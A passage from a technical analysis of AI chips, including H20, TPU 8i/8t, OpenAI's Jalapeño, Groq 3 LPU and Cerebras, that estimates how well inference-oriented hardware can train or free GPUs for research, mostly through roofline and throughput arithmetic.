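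Google also simulated a day-night cycle like DeepSeek's. Four sites trained throughout, and others joined for half of the total computation. When the extra sites doubled the available hardware, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time. This matches the ideal (0.5 + 0.5 / 2), so the simulation presumably left out most practical delays. Ordinary training took 102% of the original time, because slower exchanges and the transfer of the model to new sites cancelled the gain.

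The sites do not need identical chips. In a test with two TPU generations, the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added a further 10% variation. Making every site wait for the slowest left the hardware 16% idle. When the sites did not wait, the idle time disappeared and the text score was about the same, at 55.3% compared with 54.4% with waiting.

### Which research tolerates distance

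| Kind of work | What crosses between sites | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents and evaluations | Weights, then text and scores | Once per model version |
| Small training experiments | Code and training data, then results | Once per dataset |
| Rollouts | New weights, then finished text | Every few minutes to tens of minutes |
| Large training runs | Gradients, or weight differences with DiLoCo | Every step, or continuously in small parts |

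Agents and evaluations are least affected by distance. An agent in Europe can work with a sandbox in the United States, because the distance adds only a fraction of a second to each command. Small experiments are nearly as easy to place, if each one fits in a single site. Rollouts need a reliable link, but a slow link mainly makes them more out of date. Only large training runs can slow almost to a halt because of distance, and even these can use DiLoCo if every site can train the whole model.

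The first copy of the data can still be slow. At four bytes per token, the 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model take up 640 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can deliver in under nine minutes. Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take about an hour. Its participants downloaded the text in advance, already converted to tokens, and replaced used portions in the background. A petabyte of video would take more than nine days over a 10-gigabit link, or 11 hours at 200 gigabits per second, so agents that analyse such data should run where it is already stored.

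A training checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, for the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages. For an 8-billion-parameter model this is 96 gigabytes, which takes 77 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. For a model the size of V3 it is 8 terabytes, which takes 107 minutes. A job of that size that moved to another region every evening and back every morning would lose more than three and a half hours a day to transfers. Keeping the checkpoint at the site avoids the transfers, but the job can then resume only there.

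Regional serving sites may also have little storage for research, since serving requires storing only a few finished models. Prime Intellect's relays kept only the last five versions of the weights, about 310 gigabytes in total, to avoid running out of disk space. Its workers needed storage that survived a restart so they wouldn't have to download the model again each time.

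## Inference-leaning chips that can still train: Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU 8i

The serving fleets described so far used GPUs that companies also buy for training. Some newer chips lean towards inference. They have fast memory and do arithmetic more slowly than training chips, but they can still train models.

Nvidia's H20 is an extreme case because of export law. Nvidia made it for China, where US rules at the time limited a chip's total processing performance, a score equal to its trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* gives one threshold as 4,800. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and an H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. The score doesn't include memory, so Nvidia could raise the memory bandwidth while cutting the arithmetic speed.

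TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, 19% more than the H100. Its NVLink is as fast as the H100's, and it has the same Hopper architecture, so it can run the same software. But its sixteen-bit arithmetic rate is only 15% of the H100's. In the time it takes to read one byte, the two chips can do

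148 / 4.0 = 37 operations (H20) and 989 / 3.35 = 295 operations (H100).

### Which research should run well on an H20

The roofline model turns these figures into a prediction. For work with an arithmetic intensity of *I*, the H20's fungibility compared with an H100 should be

min(148, 4.0 × *I*) / min(989, 3.35 × *I*).

| Operations per byte | Example | H20's speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|
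| 1 | Decoding for one user with sixteen-bit weights | 119% |
| 37 | Decoding for 37 users | 119% |
| 100 | Decoding for 100 users | 44% |
| 200 | Decoding for 200 users | 22% |
| 295 or more | Long prompts and most training | 15% |

The H20 and H100 are equally fast at about 44 operations per byte. Large batches, which make overnight evaluations efficient on an H100, therefore increase throughput much less on an H20.

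These examples count only the reading of weights. Long contexts favour the H20 because comparing a token with earlier ones takes the same number of operations per byte read, whatever the batch size. In Qwen-2.5 72B, where eight attention heads share each set of keys and values, that number is 8.

DeepSeek-V3 is different. All of its 128 heads can work directly from one compressed list, so the chip does far more arithmetic on each byte of cache. For each earlier token and layer, each head uses 576 numbers for the comparison and 512 to collect the result:

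128 × 2 × (576 + 512) / (576 × 2) = 242 operations per byte.

An H100's compute can just about keep up with its memory bandwidth at that intensity. An H20 would do this part of the work at 18% of the H100's speed. V3's compression saves memory but also removes the H20's advantage on long contexts.

Agents read as well as write, and reading is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one GPU runs 32 agents on Qwen3-8B, each with a context of 10,000 tokens. At each step, an agent reads 1,000 new tokens and writes 300. The weights take 16 gigabytes and the agents' caches take 47, so the GPU loads 63 gigabytes from memory to generate one more token for each agent.

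| GPU time per agent and step, at peak speeds | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 tokens | 16 ms | 108 ms |
| Write 300 tokens, a 32nd of the batch's time | 177 ms | 148 ms |
| Total | 193 ms | 256 ms |

The H20 would do 75% as much work as the H100. If the server kept no cache and had to reprocess all 10,000 tokens at every agent step, the figure would fall to 28%. A lab with both kinds of GPU could run prefill on H100s and decoding on H20s.

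Small training experiments fit on an H20 slightly better than on an H100, with room for 6 billion parameters instead of 5 at 16 bytes each. They would just take much longer. SkyPilot's runs allow an estimate of how much. Its training steps took 7% less time on an H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and 43% more bandwidth. This suggests that memory bandwidth limited about 23% of the step on the H100. If arithmetic limited the rest, an H20 would train at

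1 / (0.77 / 0.15 + 0.23 / 1.19) = 19%

of the H100's speed, and a five-minute experiment would take about 27 minutes. The billion-parameter model that eight H100s can pretrain in eight hours would take eight H20s around two days.

### What AReaL-Hex measured

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, tested both kinds of work on real H20s. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using H20s that rented for $1.85 an hour and H800s at $5.28. Per token, rollouts cost 2.72 times as much on the H800, while training cost 3.12 times as much on the H20. (The absolute prices, about half a cent per token for the smallest model on an H800, look about a thousand times too high, but that doesn't change the ratios.)

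An H800 costs 2.85 times as much per hour, so an H20's speed relative to an H800 was

2.72 / 2.85 = 95% for rollouts and 1 / (3.12 × 2.85) = 11% for training.

The roofline predictions of 119% for rollouts and 15% for training assume that the H800s had the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth as H100s. Yan and colleagues list lower figures for the H800, 756 trillion operations per second and 2 terabytes per second, which match NVIDIA's specifications for the PCIe version of the H100. Those figures would predict 200% for rollouts and 20% for training, much further from the measurements.

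The specifications predicted the pattern well but somewhat overstated the H20's performance in both rollouts and training. Rollouts include prompts and can run in large batches, which would explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues found that five H20s trained more slowly than one H800, even though their total arithmetic rate was about the same by the paper's figures. They attribute this to the difficulty of training on many GPUs at once. At 11% of an H800's training speed each, a server of eight H20s would still be slower than a single H800.

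AReaL-Hex is a system that splits a mixed cluster of GPUs between rollouts and training. For a given split, it searches for the fastest way to run each side. It then adjusts the split, favouring GPUs with fast links for training and GPUs with high memory bandwidth for rollouts, and shifts compute between them until both sides take about the same time. The search takes two minutes for 56 GPUs.

The search depends on how long the model's answers will be, so AReaL-Hex measures this at the start of training. Gholipour and colleagues warn that lengths change as a model learns, which makes a fixed allocation of GPUs inefficient. A long run might have to repeat the search.

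For the same rental cost, a mixed cluster had on average 1.39 times the throughput of H800s alone and 2.62 times the throughput of H20s alone. H20s alone therefore had about half the throughput of H800s per dollar, or 19% per GPU. The separate tests suggested that the two would be about equal per dollar, because the combined cost of rollouts and training was nearly the same on both chips. The difficulty of training on many weak GPUs is probably the main reason they weren't. The servers exchanged data at only 5 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the speed of one of DeepSeek's network cards.

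H20s did far better when they never had to train. In another comparison, a 32-GPU mixed cluster matched 24 H800s at a third less cost. Its hourly price of $86.64 corresponds to eight H800s and 24 H20s:

8 × $5.28 + 24 × $1.85 = $86.64.

The 24 H20s had replaced 16 H800s, so each was worth 67% of an H800. A company with a research cluster of H800s and a serving fleet of H20s could get much of that benefit by running all weight updates on the H800s.

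Sending new weights from one group to the other was slow because the link carried only 1.5 gigabytes per second. The transfer took 113 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model. On average, transfers took up about 13.5% of total training time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. Sending only the changed weights, as ROSE does, should reduce this share. The tests measured speed over 30 training steps and did not compare how well the finished models performed.

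### Google's TPU 8i and TPU 8t

The H20's weak arithmetic is the result of a legal limit. Google was free to choose when it split its eighth generation of TPUs into two chips in April 2026, and it kept them much closer together. TPU 8t is for large-scale pretraining, and TPU 8i is for serving and reasoning. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give Google's own figures:

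| | TPU 8i | TPU 8t | 8i relative to 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second | 10.1 quadrillion | 12.6 quadrillion | 80% |
| HBM | 288 GB | 216 GB | 133% |
| Memory bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 132% |
| Memory on the chip itself | 384 MB | 128 MB | 300% |
| Four-bit operations per byte read | 1,174 | 1,930 | 61% |
| Chips in one pod | up to 1,024 active | 9,600 | 11% |
| Network layout | Boardfly | 3D torus | |

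A pod is the TPU's scale-up domain. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google explained the difference at Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, by saying that inference needs more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. The 8t has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, Google's previous TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes this as a way to save money. Google could presumably accept the lower bandwidth because pretraining depends less on memory speed.

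Comparing two chips' operations per byte shows how much fungibility can vary with the kind of work. The H100's ratio is eight times the H20's, and the H20's predicted fungibility also varies by a factor of eight, from 15% to 119%. The 8t's ratio is only 1.6 times the 8i's. By its specifications, an 8i should do between 80% and 132% as much work as an 8t, as long as the network doesn't slow it down. The comparison gives only the width of the range, and finding where the range lies also requires the chips' individual speeds.

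The lower end is uncertain because it comes from four-bit rates, which overstate how much training speeds up. Gupta and Mugazambi give no eight-bit or sixteen-bit rates, and ServeTheHome notes that some operations can't use four-bit numbers. If the 8i is further behind the 8t at higher precision, it will train at less than 80% of the 8t's speed.

Software should be a small obstacle. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for infrastructure, writes that "both chips can run various workloads", although each is more efficient at the workloads it was designed for. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, both support the full cycle of AI development and run the same JAX or PyTorch code as Ironwood. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, calls the 8i "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning" and also recommends it for post-training, but does not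 specify whether it should do the weight updates or only the rollouts.

### How much training fits in one 8i pod

An 8i pod is smaller than an 8t pod, but its memory would rule out very few research experiments. Its 1,024 active chips have 295 terabytes of HBM, enough for the training state of an 18-trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations.

DeepSeek-V3, which took about 57 days to train on 2,048 H800s, gives an idea of the pod's speed. Suppose the 8i's eight-bit rate is half its four-bit rate, as on the 8t, and it reaches the same share of its peak in training as the H800s did. Each 8i would then do the work of about 2.55 H800s, and one pod would need

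57 × 2,048 / (1,024 × 2.55) = 45 days.

By this estimate, a single pod of serving chips could have trained a leading model of early 2025.

The network layout could change that estimate. In a 3D torus, the chips form a grid, and each row wraps around so that its ends meet. Data between distant chips has to pass through those in between. With 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, the longest route is half of each dimension:

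8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

Boardfly connects the chips in levels. Four chips on a board form a ring, eight boards with direct links to each other form a group, and optical switches connect every group to every other. The longest route is seven hops. Shorter routes help mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send a token to any other.

Training often sends large amounts of data along predictable routes, which suits a torus. To average gradients, for example, chips can pass partial sums around a ring, and each chip sends data only to its neighbour. The distance across the whole pod then matters little, but the capacity of each link matters a great deal. On the 8i, each board has 16 external links and uses 11 of them within its group. That leaves a group with

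8 × (16 − 11) = 40 links to 35 other groups,

or about one for each. A training program that sends heavy traffic between two particular groups would quickly fill their direct link. One that spreads its traffic across all groups could use the whole network. Some programs might therefore need a different division of work to run well on an 8i. ServeTheHome reports that the 8i supports several network layouts, so Google may also be able to wire a pod differently.

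The 8t has special-purpose circuits called SparseCores, which handle irregular memory access and some of the data exchange between chips. The 8i instead has an engine that quickly combines results from different cores during decode. Training also involves adding up partial results, but Google built the engine to reduce delays in decoding, and its effect on large gradient exchanges is unknown.

### Why small losses grow with the number of chips

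A company could try to make up for 20% less arithmetic per chip by using 25% more chips. To match one 8t pod of 9,600 chips, it would need 12,000 8i chips, which would fill twelve pods that have to exchange gradients over a slower network.

The sixteen-bit gradients of a model with 550 billion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes. If each pod first adds up its own gradients, every chip holds about 1 gigabyte of the result and must send about 2 gigabytes to complete the exchange with the other pods. Google's Virgo network for the 8t can carry 47 petabits per second between two halves of a cluster of 134,000 chips, or about 44 gigabytes per second per chip. At that speed the exchange takes a twentieth of a second. At 1 gigabyte per second per chip it takes two seconds, which would make a four-second training step 50% longer unless the chips could keep calculating during the exchange. Gupta and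 Mugazambi describe Virgo only for the 8t, so the 8i's network speed per chip could be near either figure.

Delays also add up, because all chips have to wait for the slowest one before they can start the next step. Suppose each chip is late in one step out of 10,000. The share of steps in which at least one of *N* chips is late is

1 − 0.9999^*N*.

The chance that at least one chip is late in a given step is 0.08% for eight chips, 10% for 1,024 and 70% for 12,000. If a late chip adds one second to a five-second step, an experiment on eight chips hardly slows down, but a run on 12,000 takes 14% longer.

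Failures work the same way. If each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours (nearly six years), a run on 12,000 chips has a failure about every four hours. Losing half an hour each time to restart from a checkpoint would use up 12% of the run's time. Vahdat says the 8t's target is over 97% productive time and warns that at this scale each percentage point can mean days of training. To reach the target, Google designed the 8t system to detect faulty links and route data around them without stopping the job. When a chip fails, optical switches can replace it with a spare, and the job resumes from a checkpoint.

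None of this matters much for experiments on a few chips. A run on a single 8i pod should lose little more than expected from the chip comparison, but a run across many pods could lose far more. DiLoCo might avoid some of that loss, since each pod has enough memory for the complete training state.

### Measurements by late 2026

No one seems to have published a measurement of how fast an 8i trains. In November 2026, Google Cloud still listed both the 8i and the 8t as "coming soon". In September, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported the first independent inference results for a recent TPU, but they were for Ironwood, which delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in eight-bit serving. The article mentions the 8i only as an upcoming product.

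Google claims that the TPU 8i delivers up to 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood for inference, and that the TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for training. These figures describe different work, so they can't show how the 8i and 8t would compare on the same training job.

For now, companies that serve models on TPUs have to use Ironwood or older chips. Google sells Ironwood for both training and inference, in pods of 9,216 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training but also for inference. A fleet like that has no separate inference chip, so moving it from serving to research should lose little chip speed.

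A third member of the eighth generation, the TPU 8tx, combines the 8t's silicon with the 8i's Boardfly network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google sells it mainly for inference on confidential data but also recommends it for small-scale training. Kumari's *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* reports that customers can serve a model, fine-tune it and train agents by reinforcement learning on the same machines. Boardfly therefore seems suitable for modest training runs, although Google has published no speeds for the 8tx either. Once all three chips are available, researchers could run the same training job on each. Any difference in performance between the 8t and the 8tx would come mainly from the network, and any difference between the 8tx and the 8i mainly from the chip.

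## Chips not designed to train: OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU

Google's TPU 8i supports the same training software as its sister chip, but two other 2026 chips, OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, have no announced way to train models. In research, they could therefore increase training only indirectly, by taking over inference and freeing GPUs to train.

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls it a blank-slate design for language-model inference. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design it for training and so still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

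### How Jalapeño places weights and caches

On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a shared system of caches and connections. Each read takes a while, and the GPU hides the delay by working on large batches. Jalapeño instead divides its cores and HBM into slices. Each group of cores has a short path to its own slice of memory, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026). The software assigns weights and parts of the KV cache to each slice.

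Suppose a chip has eight slices and a layer's table of weights has 8,192 columns. Each slice stores 1,024 columns and multiplies the incoming numbers by them. It then sends its results, 1,024 numbers per token, to the other slices over a dedicated network on the chip, while the weights stay where they are. The cache can be split in the same way, for example by attention head.

Shorter delays help most when batches are small. Running DeepSeek R1 for a single user, Jalapeño generated 700 tokens per second, compared with 169 for Nvidia's GB300.

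Jalapeño also has plenty of compute for prefill. A revised version does 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations per second and reads 15.4 terabytes per second from memory, or about 870 operations per byte. The TPU 8i does 1,174 operations per byte, so Jalapeño has somewhat more memory bandwidth relative to its compute, but the difference is much smaller than that between the H20 and the H100.

Some operators use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. OpenAI decided against this because the mix of work keeps changing. Suppose a company assigns 40 of its 100 chips to prefill and 60 to decode, and demand then shifts so that prefill makes up 60% of the work. The 40 prefill chips can keep only 27 decode chips busy, so the other 33 sit idle. Separate groups also have to send each KV cache across the network. Shan and colleagues add that a fixed split can still be better where demand is large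 and predictable.

Research varies especially widely in its mix of reading and writing, so a fleet that isn't split into separate chips for each should suit it well. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "balanced and fungible accelerator", meaning that it can switch between the phases of inference, not between inference and training.

### What OpenAI measured

In August 2026 OpenAI published results for three open models on InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At peak throughput, Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's chips.

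The watts are the chips' rated power: 700 for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying OpenAI's figures by these ratings gives the throughput of each chip:

| Model | Compared with | Jalapeño's throughput per rated watt | Jalapeño's throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 111% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 77% |

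On the two larger models, a Jalapeño did about four fifths of the work of a GB300 at half the rated power.

Rated power is a rough basis for comparison. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, and OpenAI gives no measured figure for Nvidia's chips. The ratings also leave out the power used by ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Shan and colleagues estimate that a complete system of 128 Jalapeños uses roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip, including the rack of ordinary processors beside it. When they counted all the electricity a data centre uses, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every case.

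The largest advantage OpenAI reports is 104-fold, on DeepSeek R1 when each user gets 169 tokens per second. That was the GB300 system's top speed, and it left almost no capacity for other users. A lab that runs many agents at moderate speed should expect an advantage closer to those in the table.

There is no fully independent comparison. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell. Compared with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt at about the same cost per token. Only Rubin had the benefit of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together.

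For research, the biggest gap in the evidence on Jalapeño is the lack of published results on AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of long coding sessions. A test with a single 8,000-token question does not show how well the system reuses or moves caches.

### Deployment by December 2026

OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. Tom’s Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* describes the chip as already deployed internally but gives no quantity. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) still described OpenAI's use of its own chips as a plan for later in the year. Shan and colleagues expected production to grow gradually during 2027 and most of the output to come near the end of that year.

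At the end of 2026, Jalapeño was probably a very small part of OpenAI's serving fleet. But on 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, of talks about installing some 300 megawatts of the chips at one site. At 1,250 watts each, that would be about 240,000 chips.

### New kernels for new models

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a particular chip. OpenAI tunes Jalapeño's kernels by hand, much like assembly code, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Each new model family needs new kernels.

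OpenAI's team used its coding agent Codex to bring three open models to high performance on the chip within two months, although none of them were in the chip's original production plan. DeepSeek R1 was a serious test because OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it ran this benchmark, according to Shan and colleagues. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

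Two months is an upper estimate for three well-tuned models, and a first working version of one may take far less time. Once the models ran, the team went from splitting a large model over eight chips to 32 in eight days, and throughput at some speeds more than doubled in under two weeks.

How much this matters to a lab depends on what it changes between experiments. New training data, prompts, agent tools and reinforcement-learning algorithms don't change the architecture, so the existing kernels still work. A wider model changes the size of the tables, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that OpenAI has Codex search for the best kernel for each size, including how early to fetch data from memory. A new kind of attention needs an entirely new kernel.

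Architecture searches are therefore a poor fit for Jalapeño. SkyPilot's agent got about 700 valid results in eight hours, and even an hour of kernel work for each new design would have slowed it greatly. A lab would do better to search on GPUs and write Jalapeño kernels only for the best designs.

It also need not tune every kernel. If tuned code takes two days to write and runs ten times as fast as a simple version, waiting for it saves time only when

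*T* > 48 + *T* / 10,

where *T* is the job's length in hours with the simple version. That means jobs of more than about 53 hours. A short evaluation of an unusual model could just run slowly.

Token probabilities could also differ between rollouts on Jalapeño and a trainer on GPUs, because the two use different kernels and perhaps different number formats. Shan and colleagues confirmed that models on Jalapeño and on Nvidia chips got similar scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but similar scores don't rule out this mismatch.

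### Is there a physical obstacle to training?

Nothing in the published design obviously prevents Jalapeño from training models. Its matrix units hold weights in place while data flows past them, as do those in Google's TPUs, which are used for training. It also has 32-bit units that could handle an optimizer's small weight updates, and OpenAI's engineers have run a fluid simulation and the video game *Doom* on it.

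The network is better than those in many training clusters. Up to 2,048 chips can form one scale-up domain, in which each chip has 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth within its rack and 200 between racks. DeepSeek's H800s had 50 gigabytes per second between servers. The CPUs attached to one 128-chip rack have 24 terabytes of main memory, which could hold a lot of optimizer state.

Jalapeño lacks the software needed for training, including kernels for the backward pass and a way to divide the optimizer's work. The results would also have to be tested for accuracy. The number formats may be another obstacle. The matrix units use the MXFP family, whose four-bit format did worse than NVFP4 in Nvidia's training tests. An eight-bit format might be good enough, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely in eight bits. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, Jalapeño can't currently be used for training, and how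 well it would train with better software can't be predicted from the published figures.

### Groq 3: a rack with less memory than one GPU

The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) differs much more from a GPU. Nvidia licensed its technology from the chip company Groq and hired many of Groq's engineers in a deal worth $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the system was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it.

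The Groq 3 LPU uses 500 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast kind of memory on the chip itself, for working memory and has no HBM. NVIDIA gives the SRAM's bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, about seven times that of a Rubin GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM. An LPX rack combines 256 LPUs, for a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM.

Each LPU does up to 1.23 quadrillion eight-bit operations per second, which comes to

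1,230 / 150 = 8.2 operations per byte.

With eight-bit weights, each user adds two operations per byte of weights read, so about four users keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 users for a sixteen-bit model on an H100.

Such small batches leave little time for chips to coordinate, so the LPU's compiler plans all the work before a program starts. It fixes the clock cycle in which each unit calculates and each link carries data. No chip has to request data from another or wait for a busy link. NVIDIA reports that in a test by Artificial Analysis, this let Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, generate 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens.

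The price of this speed is capacity. At four bits each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model need

10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes, and 500 / 128 = 3.9 racks.

Four racks, with 1,024 chips in total, would have 12 gigabytes left over. That is enough for one 100,000-token context if the model's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. Nvidia gives the chip's speed only for eight-bit arithmetic, and eight-bit weights would need eight racks. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* raised the same concern about trillion-parameter models when Nvidia announced the rack.

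Training needs still more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the SRAM of an entire rack could hold the training state of 8 billion parameters, slightly less than a single H200 can hold, with no room left for activations.

### What the LPU can do for research

Nvidia expects customers to use LPX racks together with racks of Rubin GPUs, and offers three ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs do prefill and hand over the KV cache, and the LPUs do all of the decoding.
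- The GPUs keep the cache and do attention, and the LPUs do the feed-forward layers, which include a mixture-of-experts model's experts. For every token, data has to cross between the racks at each full-attention layer.
- The LPUs run a small draft model, and the GPUs check its proposals.

Only the first arrangement moves all decoding off the GPUs, and it works only if weights and caches fit in SRAM. With the largest models, an LPX rack mostly speeds up the GPUs' responses. More Than Moore reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested at the announcement that Groq chips could make up as much as a quarter of an installation.

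Groq 3 LPUs are weak at bulk work. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports from Nvidia's talk that total efficiency falls as the LPUs take on more of the work, and that GPUs remain best when only throughput matters. It also reports that one rack running Gemma 4 decodes 11,000 tokens per second. If that is the rack's total, it is about half the rate LMSYS got from each eight-GPU H100 server running DeepSeek's model, which uses a similar number of weights per token. Overnight evaluations and most rollouts are therefore better suited to GPUs or Jalapeños.

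But a few slow rollouts often hold up a whole training step, and an LPU could help a lot with these. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes almost ten minutes at 34 tokens per second and about six seconds at 3,431. A system like TIDE, which already moves unfinished rollouts from one GPU to another, could send the last few to an LPX rack. The same speed would help a single agent whose long chain of reasoning cannot be split up. Nobody seems to have tested either use, and the time comparison assumes a model small enough to run at Gemma's speed.

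Reinforcement learning also suits the fixed schedule better than architecture research does. Each training step changes the values of the weights but not the size of the tables that hold them, so one schedule should work for every version of the model. The compiler has to produce a new schedule for a new architecture, and it may not support unfamiliar operations. Choices that depend on the data, such as which experts a token goes to, are also hard to schedule because the compiler runs before the data is available.

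### Cerebras: training with the weights outside the chip

The LPU's small memory may not by itself prevent it from training large models, because Cerebras trains models on chips that also rely on SRAM. Each Cerebras processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), which describes it as optimized for training. By the 16-byte rule, that would hold the training state of fewer than 3 billion parameters. Yet Cerebras (2024) presented Jais-30B, an Arabic language model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, whose training state would take about 480 gigabytes.

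Cerebras gets around the limit by keeping the weights outside the wafer, in a separate memory system called MemoryX, and streaming them in, a method it calls weight streaming. MemoryX sends in the weights of one layer, the wafer applies them to the whole batch, and the next layer's weights follow. In the backward pass, the gradients stream out. According to Cerebras' *Scaling Up and Out*, processors beside the external memory run the optimizer, so Adam's running averages never have to enter the wafer.

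Streaming the weights would be far too slow when decoding for one user, but it works for training because the wafer applies each weight to thousands of tokens at a time.

Cerebras says its later systems offer 24 to 1,200 terabytes of external memory. The training state of a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes, so even the smallest configuration would hold it. Cerebras (2024) reported in December that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had started training a model of that size on a single system. This shows that the memory works, but one machine would take far too long to finish the run.

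Could an LPX rack do the same? It does have slower memory, 12 terabytes of DDR5 according to NVIDIA, which could hold the training state of 750 billion parameters. Suppose it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 tokens at a time. The arithmetic would take

6 × 70 billion × 50,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or about 0.17 seconds at 40% of the rack's eight-bit peak. In that time the rack would have to load the sixteen-bit weights twice and send out the gradients once, at 6 bytes per parameter. That is 420 gigabytes, or about 2.5 terabytes per second. Cerebras' external memory was designed for 4, so the rate is high but not absurd. If the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the layers' inputs would take another 66 gigabytes, which fits in the SRAM if the chips recompute the other activations.

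So on-chip memory alone doesn't rule out training. But Cerebras built its memory system, optimizer and software around the method, and Nvidia has described nothing similar for the LPX. Nvidia assigns training to the Rubin GPUs.

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) includes Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers. To train large models, a Cerebras system installed only for serving would also need enough external memory.

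### How many GPUs inference chips can free

If inference takes up a share *s* of a research cluster's GPU time, moving all of it to chips like Jalapeño multiplies the time available for training by

1 / (1 − *s*).

The table applies this to a cluster of 1,000 GB300s, assuming that each Jalapeño does 80% as much inference as a GB300.

| Share of GPU time spent on inference | Training time after the move | Jalapeños to take over existing inference | Jalapeños to keep the same mix of work |
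|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 417 | 625 |
| One half | 2 times | 625 | 1,250 |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 875 | 2,917 |

The last column is larger because more training often requires more inference. At a 70% inference share, 300 GPUs' worth of training needs 700 GPUs' worth of inference. If all 1,000 GPUs train, they need rollouts equal to the output of 2,333 GB300s, or 2,917 Jalapeños. A lab that moved only the existing 700 GPUs' worth of inference to Jalapeños wouldn't generate rollouts fast enough to keep all 1,000 GPUs training. If it used the freed GPUs for pretraining experiments instead, the smaller number of Jalapeños would be enough.

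The one-third figure is roughly Dean's forecast for agents and synthetic data, excluding rollouts. The 70% figure is at the low end of the rollout measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite. The 80% figure comes from short requests at peak throughput, so the real number of chips could be quite different for agents with long contexts.

A single large training run would still be difficult if the freed GPUs were scattered over many small sites, but the Jalapeños could be far from the GPUs.

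Even when the research cluster has no inference left to move, more Jalapeños can free GPUs for training by serving customers. Most of OpenAI's current serving hardware can presumably train, and Friar says the company aims to match each workload to the strongest system for it. On the same assumptions, 1,250 Jalapeños could take over customer traffic from 1,000 GB300s, freeing those GPUs for training without reducing service. The 240,000 chips under discussion for the SB Energy site could free about 192,000 GB300s.
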